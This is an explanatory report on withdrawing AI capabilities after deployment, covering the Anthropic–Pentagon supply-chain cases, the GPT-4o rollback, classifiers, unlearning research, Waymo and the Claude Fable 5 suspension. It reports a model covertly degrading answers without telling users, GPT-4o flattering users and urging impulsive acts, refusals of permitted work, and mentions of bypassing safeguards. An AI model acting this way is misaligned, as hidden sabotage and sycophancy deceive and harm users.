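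### Five ways to deploy a model

| Arrangement | Who can change or remove the model | Can the user refuse a change? | Can the user keep an old version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, for everyone at once | No | Only while the developer offers it |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company, using versions from the developer | No | Only while the cloud company offers it |
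| Model on the user's device | The maker, through updates that the owner installs | Yes | Yes, but without later fixes |
| Isolated customer network | The customer, using versions from the developer | Yes | Yes, as far as the technology goes |
| Open weights | Anyone who holds a copy | Yes | Yes, indefinitely |

A developer that runs its own service can replace or remove a model for all users, and the change takes effect at each user's next request. When Claude Fable 5 went out of service for a time in June 2026, its users had no copy of their own to keep running. Developers often let business customers stay on a date-stamped version so that the customers' software behaves predictably, but only until the developer retires that version.

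Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that model developers have no access to the accounts where it keeps their models. A developer that wants to withdraw a model there needs the cloud company to act, and their contract determines how fast that happens. Microsoft has set its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models, and they have not always matched OpenAI's. Users still have no copy to keep, but a model that one seller has dropped can remain available from another.

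### Apple's news summaries

A model that runs on a phone or laptop is the most like a processor feature, because the owner holds the copy and the maker can change it only through an update.

In late 2024 Apple gave recent iPhones a feature that uses a language model on the phone to condense several notifications into a line or two. In December the BBC complained that the feature had attributed to it a false story that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. More errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played.

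On 16 January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, its phone operating system. It released the finished version to everyone on 27 January, a little over six weeks after the BBC's complaint. The phones went back to showing the news organisations' own headlines. Other apps kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics.

Apple writes and signs its software, as Intel does with microcode, but Apple also runs the servers that deliver updates and can install them overnight on phones whose owners allow it. An owner could keep the news summaries by declining iOS 18.3, but would then miss the security fixes in the same release, including one for a flaw that Apple said attackers might already have exploited. Owners who had installed the update could not easily go back, because iPhones install only versions that Apple still signs, and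 Apple normally stops signing older versions soon after releasing a new one.

Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, released in September 2025. Owners now had to opt in, and Apple warned that a summary could change the meaning of a headline.

Apple had far more control over delivery than Intel did, but its withdrawal still took weeks and did not reach phones whose owners never updated.

### Open weights after release

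A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all control over delivery. It can delete the files from its own page, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down the copies it finds, but neither can delete copies on other people's computers. Running the model requires no contact with the developer, so the developer cannot block its use. If the developer releases a new version without the capability, anyone who wants the capability can keep the old one.

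In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took them down within about a day because they had forgotten to test the models for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files and put copies back online. Users also adapt and compress models, and a search for exact copies would miss these altered versions.

Intel could count on processor owners wanting its later fixes. The publisher of an open-weight model has less to offer users who update, because a downloaded model keeps working as well as it did at first. It falls behind newer models, but that matters little to someone who kept it for one particular capability.

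Because nobody can recall a published open-weight model, developers of closed models are also limited in what they can achieve by withdrawing a capability. The UK AI safety institute estimates that open-weight models trail leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that is right, a developer that withdraws a dangerous hacking capability from a leading hosted model may have only about half a year before somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. The gap may differ in other fields.

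### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

When a customer runs a model on an isolated network, the developer still decides what goes into an update, but the customer controls whether it reaches the model. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude this way. In 2026, two federal courts considered how much power this arrangement left Anthropic.

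The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes most of the background as undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

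In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, another Department platform, and the Department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms, and two days later the company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced in a post that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence work, and required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic received the formal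 notice on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, sent it revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Michael had also written the four-page memorandum on which the designation rested. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that its contract terms amounted to an "operational veto". He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked the episode to Palantir, a data-analysis company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had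 told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

### What Anthropic could change after delivery

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) maintains that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch" for models on the Department's secure networks. According to the brief, Anthropic's staff could not log in to change or stop a running model, and the company could not directly see how the Department used Claude. Michael had listed ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, and had mentioned company engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give those engineers access, and that the Department would supervise their work.

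A deployed Claude model's weights do not change with use, and Anthropic cannot patch the model as a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before each replacement, cloud providers and the Department test the new model with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

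The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use, and binds customers to its usage policy. On the Department's networks, only the training could still affect an answer, because its effects are part of the weights. Claude Gov's monitoring software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The usage policy was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

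The government's lawyers repeatedly mentioned a problem in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some prompts. But the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve it.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. By then the government had changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that they feared Anthropic would deliberately subvert an update.

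Judge Lin accepted that a supplier could try to hide something in an update, but many defence suppliers could do the same, and she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would. She also found no explanation in the record of why the Department's own tests would miss hidden biases. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as applying to covert acts, not to an open dispute over contract terms. She set the designation aside on this ground and several others, including that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

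Her findings about access may reassure a customer that fears interference, but they also mean that Anthropic could not recall a dangerous model from that customer. A recall would require the same kill switch that worried the Pentagon. If Anthropic found a serious flaw in a deployed version of Claude Gov, it could warn the Department and offer a replacement, but the Department would decide whether to stop using the old version.

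### Control over the next version

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after it delivered them or their updates. The court also noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which had safeguards built in.

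At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had left room for this line of questioning by acknowledging in its brief that it could influence its models before deployment.

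On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas that Rao joined. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, they answered the point about the kill switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, control over delivery protects a customer only for a while, because the customer will eventually need a newer model and the developer decides how to train it.

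The 2018 law is broader than the one in the California case. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and the majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects that this treats open licence terms like hostile acts.

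The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. It found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its protected speech. It also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since seen the Department's reasons, responded, and lost. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over investigating how each contractor used Claude.

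Control over the next version is a weak means of withdrawing a feature already deployed. If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse a task, the copy already on the Department's network would still perform it. The Department could also test the new model and reject it, although tests can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the testers did not think of. The argument about future versions still has some force, because models quickly become outdated. A customer that froze the best closed model today could expect even open-weight models to catch up with it in cyber work within months.

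The Department could also buy its next model from someone else. The owner of an Intel chip can get microcode only from Intel, but Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. A developer's control over content therefore constrains a customer only while the customer prefers that developer's next model to a competitor's.

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

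Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. CCIA quotes her objection that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce such restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

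Henderson was writing about limits on use, but the majority's reading could extend to recalls. A developer that openly reserved the right to remove a capability from a military customer's copy, even for safety reasons, could deny a function in the majority's sense. The developer might then lose its defence contracts by keeping control over delivery.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. One designation is therefore void, but the other remains in force, and Claude stays excluded from the Department's supply chain.

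On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and that the Secretary skipped the notice Congress required.

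Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the litigation as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, treated the petition for rehearing as undecided on 20 November. He expected the full court to grant it, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change what the law counts as a supply chain risk, but it would not give Anthropic access to a copy of Claude on the Department's network.

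## Whether one AI capability can be switched off separately

Intel could switch off TSX and leave the rest of the processor working because TSX has its own instructions and CPUID bits. A language model, by contrast, uses the same weights to look for dangerous software bugs, explain a function to a beginner and translate a letter, and its developer has no list of the weights that serve only the first task.

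A developer can still intervene in several places, from the software around the model to the model as a whole:

| Where the developer intervenes | What users lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Actions such as searching the web or issuing a refund | Whatever the model can do by producing text |
| System prompt | Behaviour that the new instructions discourage | The ability, and often some of the behaviour |
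| Safeguard classifier | Answers to the requests it flags | The ability, for exempt users and for requests it misses |
| Routing to another model | The stronger model's answers to flagged requests | The stronger model for everything else |
| Return to an earlier version | Everything the newer version added | Whatever the earlier version could do |
| Retraining | Some or all of the ability | Possibly a hidden remnant of it, and weaker skills elsewhere |
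| Taking the model down | The whole model | Other models with the same ability |

### Features built around a model

Browsing, memory and image editing are the AI features most like TSX, because a developer usually connects them to the model through separate software. In June 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o3-pro, which used the same underlying model as o3. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro could search the web and remember facts about its users, but could not generate images or use canvas, a panel for editing text and code beside the chat. OpenAI told people who wanted images to switch to o3 or another model, so the same underlying model had image generation in one product but not in the other.

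In May 2026 OpenAI left canvas out of its GPT-5.5 models, moved the editing functions into the chat, and let paying users keep canvas for a while through older models. OpenAI can also withdraw part of a feature, much as Intel disabled HLE and kept RTM. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record that in October 2026 it stopped some business customers from creating custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Those customers' existing GPTs kept working until a retirement date.

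Settings outside the weights are just as easy to reverse. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its Standard and Light levels, and mistakenly did the same at the Extended level. On 4 February it restored the Extended level and kept the intended reductions.

Removing a tool from an AI assistant does not remove the related knowledge, so a coding assistant that can no longer run programs can still write them for the user to run. A broad tool may also be able to do what a removed, narrower one did. If an assistant can run any command on a computer, removing its browser may not cut it off from the web, so the developer has to restrict its network connection as well.

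### Instructions, classifiers and routing

When an ability is in a model's weights, the quickest ways to restrict it act on the request or the answer and leave the model unchanged. The simplest is to edit the system prompt, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Such an edit can also discourage an unwanted behaviour, but the model remains capable of it and may not follow the instruction every time.

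Deciding what a safeguard classifier should block is difficult. In cybersecurity, attackers and the programmers who repair flaws use the same skill to find them, and may send almost identical requests. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company trains models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming, to refuse clearly malicious requests, and uses classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that these measures might hinder developers and security professionals while it adjusted them.

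Under the scheme in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified defenders can use more of the model's cyber abilities than other users can, while OpenAI continues to restrict risky requests. The scheme restricts these abilities rather than withdrawing them, since they have to stay in the model for the verified users.

A developer can also send a flagged request to a different model. OpenAI did this in Codex, its programming assistant, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). When a classifier detected suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sent the entire request to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyber tasks, and notified the user. After repeated flags, it could send all of that user's requests there until the user obtained trusted access or OpenAI lifted the measure. Vaughan found dozens of reports from programmers whose legitimate work had triggered the classifier.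 They still got answers, but from a model that was weaker at that work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with a similar arrangement in June 2026.

Routing can also send a conversation to a model that handles it better. In September 2025 OpenAI was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which handled them better than its faster model did. In October it trained GPT-5 Instant to handle them equally well and began using it instead. Routing let OpenAI improve the answers immediately, before it had retrained GPT-5 Instant.

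### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was a widely used model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking it for comments on an outline and receiving praise such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged the more serious problem that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

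The cause was the training. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good responses. It then scores the model's own responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts relative to the others affects how the finished model behaves.

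For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal probably made the model even more agreeable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, had attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback.

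OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch. Its offline tests, run on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no launch test that measured it. It launched the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

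By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It reversed the update in two steps:

1. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
2. On Monday it began moving ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

A user known as Pliny the Liberator published what he presented as the system prompts from before and after the change. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that instructions could solve the problem. He told Goldman that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

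The second step also removed everything else in the update. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced at its release that it "improved both intelligence and personality". LatestLY's *OpenAI Releases Improved GPT-4o With Memory Saving, Enhanced STEM Problem-Solving* adds that the update was better at saving memories and solving problems in science and mathematics. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions keeping any of these improvements. Their value is hard to judge because OpenAI published no benchmark scores for the update.

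OpenAI could not have removed only the flattery. It had combined several changes into one set of weights and suspected that the combination was at fault, so it would have had to train another version with a different mix of signals and test it again. Restoring the earlier version was faster because OpenAI still had its weights. That version, which OpenAI called "more balanced", was also somewhat sycophantic. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who studies sycophancy, told Goldman that fully addressing the problem would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

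OpenAI had a similar experience with a smaller model, o4-mini, in June 2025. It updated the model to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring then detected more content flags, and OpenAI rolled back the whole update within a week.

A rollback also works only for recent changes. OpenAI could undo the April update with little loss because the previous version was nearly as good. If a model has had a dangerous skill since launch, the only version without it may be a much older model that is worse at everything.

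### Retraining a model or retiring it

Retraining can in principle remove one ability from a model's weights and leave the rest intact. Anthropic tried a form of this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after restricting access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking skills. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company's announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the new model's cyber capabilities, which meant trying to hold back this one skill while the others improved.

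The outcome is consistent with partial success. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Anthropic's own test report. It puts Opus 4.7 ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in general capabilities, but says its cyber skills remained at about the same level. Outsiders cannot tell how much the special training contributed to this result, because Anthropic did not release a version trained without it for comparison. Anthropic also added safeguards beyond training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes classifiers that block high-risk requests and a verification programme for security work.

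Taking the whole model down removes the unwanted ability along with every other, but even a withdrawal can be partial. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model available through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Developers also usually replace a retired model with a newer one. After OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on its successors. Retiring a model achieves little if its successor has the same dangerous ability.

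### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, withdrew a capability in November 2026 by limiting where its cars could drive. It had offered passengers freeway trips in California for a year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

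Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways the same day, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as California, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The cars kept serving city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. The company also continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it had not removed the software's ability to drive there.

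Waymo had used this kind of limit before. After problems with flooded roads, it changed its cars' "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions in which they might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, shows that Waymo applied the change to every affected car on 20 April 2026. Waymo owns all of these cars, so it could make the change without asking anyone.

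The method suits driving because a map shows which roads are freeways, and a car can avoid them without changing how it steers or brakes. Anyone can check the result by looking at where the cars go. Requests to a language model aren't labeled by purpose, so a classifier has to infer from the text whether someone wants to repair a flaw or exploit it. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on where it can act, such as which networks or accounts it can use.

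A limit of this kind is crude, because Waymo gave up all driverless freeway trips over a fault that concerned closed lanes. It had already tried a narrower repair. In April 2026 six cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving both times. It then wrote software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All 3,871 affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, though Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

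The incidents then resumed, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Waymo, none caused a collision or injury. Waymo recalled 4,488 cars later that month, and its only remedy was to keep them off freeways while it worked on another repair. That limit took effect in a day, but after two rounds of restrictions and a software update, Waymo still had no repair that it and the regulator could trust.

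### How to tell that a capability is gone

A program can check whether a processor offers TSX by reading a few CPUID bits, but a language model has no equivalent record of its skills, so people have to test for them.

A test can prove that a model has a skill, because the model only has to use it once. A failed test is weaker evidence that the skill is gone, because the model may instead have refused, misunderstood the question or needed a different wording. Tests also miss problems they weren't designed to measure. GPT-4o, for example, passed all of OpenAI's formal checks while flattering its users.

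The same problem can persist after a maker announces a repair, as it did with Waymo's cars. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo declared the repair complete, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

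Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove an ability or a body of knowledge from a trained model. Researchers usually train the model further, using one set of examples of what it should lose and another of what it should keep. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve such methods in three families. One family pushes the model away from its old answers, another disrupts its internal representation of the subject, and the third trains it to decline to answer. A model trained to decline may still have the knowledge, so calling this "removal" may be inaccurate.

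Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never learned the ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses such a model as its standard and judges a removal by how much of the ability testers can recover when they try hard. By this measure, many removals are shallow. The model no longer shows the ability in ordinary use, but a latent form of it remains and can return.

However, some tests may exaggerate how shallow these removals are. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some tests give the model so much new information that they teach it the subject again, and a tester may then conclude that the knowledge was there all along. Results also varied greatly between tasks, so a removal that looks complete on one kind of question may look poor on another. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University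 and the UK AI Security Institute among others, concluded that current tests can either overstate or understate how well a removal worked. They proposed that testers add as little information as possible and consider the task for which they need the result.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that knowledge which seemed to be gone when each question was asked only once often reappeared over several turns of conversation. Stronger unlearning made this less likely but also made the models' answers worse in general. The study covered only two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown. The trade-off is what one would expect if the unwanted knowledge shares weights with useful knowledge. Fully withdrawing TSX, by contrast, did not make the processor worse at arithmetic.

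The January 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs* concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some completeness, robustness or practicality. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model has forgotten something, and researchers have not settled how to define what it should forget. Defining what to forget may be the harder problem for a skill such as finding software flaws, because a model that knew nothing about flaws would also write less secure code.

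The importance of a shallow removal depends on who holds the weights. People who adapt an open-weight model may partly or fully restore the ability, either deliberately or by accident while training the model for something else. With a hosted model, only the developer can change the weights, unless it sells further training as a service. But the developer's next update could bring the ability back, and users could still encounter remnants of it in conversation.

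Testing only the model also misses the software around it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for systems that use search, memory, tools and other agents. It concludes that testing the model is not enough to show that something has been removed from such a system, or that it will stay removed after later updates. Even after a model unlearns a document, it can retrieve any copy left in its memory store or in the files it searches. To withdraw knowledge from the whole product, the developer has to find and remove those copies too, and repeat the tests whenever the model or anything connected to it changes.

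## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, switched it off for every customer on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. This is the closest AI counterpart to Intel's TSX withdrawals, because customers had already built the model into their products, and calls that worked on the afternoon of 12 June failed that night. But the decision to suspend Fable 5 came from the US government, whereas Intel itself decided to withdraw TSX.

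### Visible and hidden limits at launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small group of security organisations, but different safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would flag requests to Fable 5 that involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that showed signs of distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer the flagged requests, and users would see a notice each time. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

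Anthropic hid another limit from users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) traces it to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, where Anthropic publishes its safety tests. The limit applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, and this was "not visible to the user". The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

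AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said losing access "in an under the table fashion" was appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

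Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limit visible. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the company's explanation on his blog. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with few false positives, and release the model sooner, but it now considered that choice "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and programs that called the model through the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

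Programs can detect when Fable 5's visible safeguards refuse a request, much as they can detect that TSX is disabled from the RTM_ALWAYS_ABORT bit or the abort itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for programmers, explains that a refused request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and the name of the classifier responsible. The program can then try another model.

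With the hidden limit, the program received what looked like an ordinary answer. The equivalent in a processor would be a transaction that reported success after doing only part of the work. Users had no reason to try another model and could not report false positives, so they could not check Anthropic's assurance that there were few.

People disguise requests to get them past an AI model's safeguards, which gave Anthropic a reason for secrecy that Intel did not have with TSX transactions. But Anthropic had accepted visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more immediate harm. It said it hid the limit on AI research to save time.

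### The directive of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, gave US officials a report on how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

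A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter's main requirement: until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export of the models, "including deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's own country.

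Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and he threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawyers disputed whether export rules apply to a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who receives answers to prompts never gets the weights or the source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported anything.

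### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter restricted access to both models for foreign nationals but not for US citizens. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, but the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and a user's location does not reveal their nationality. Many requests also reach the model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warned that a company's systems might automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model. Anthropic might not know who that employee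 was, let alone their nationality.

The government may have wanted this outcome. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official's account of a call that Friday night between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the official, Amodei had realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

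Two weeks later, the government found a way to restrict access without checking each user's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Checking organisations against a list was practical for Mythos 5, which had few customers, but not for a model sold to the general public, and Fable 5 remained suspended.

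### What customers and resellers saw

Willison could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time, after Anthropic had announced the suspension. He ran a script that sent the model "hi" about once a minute. It received a reply just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. The 404 ("not found") error included a notice that Fable 5 was not available, an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, and a link to Anthropic's statement.

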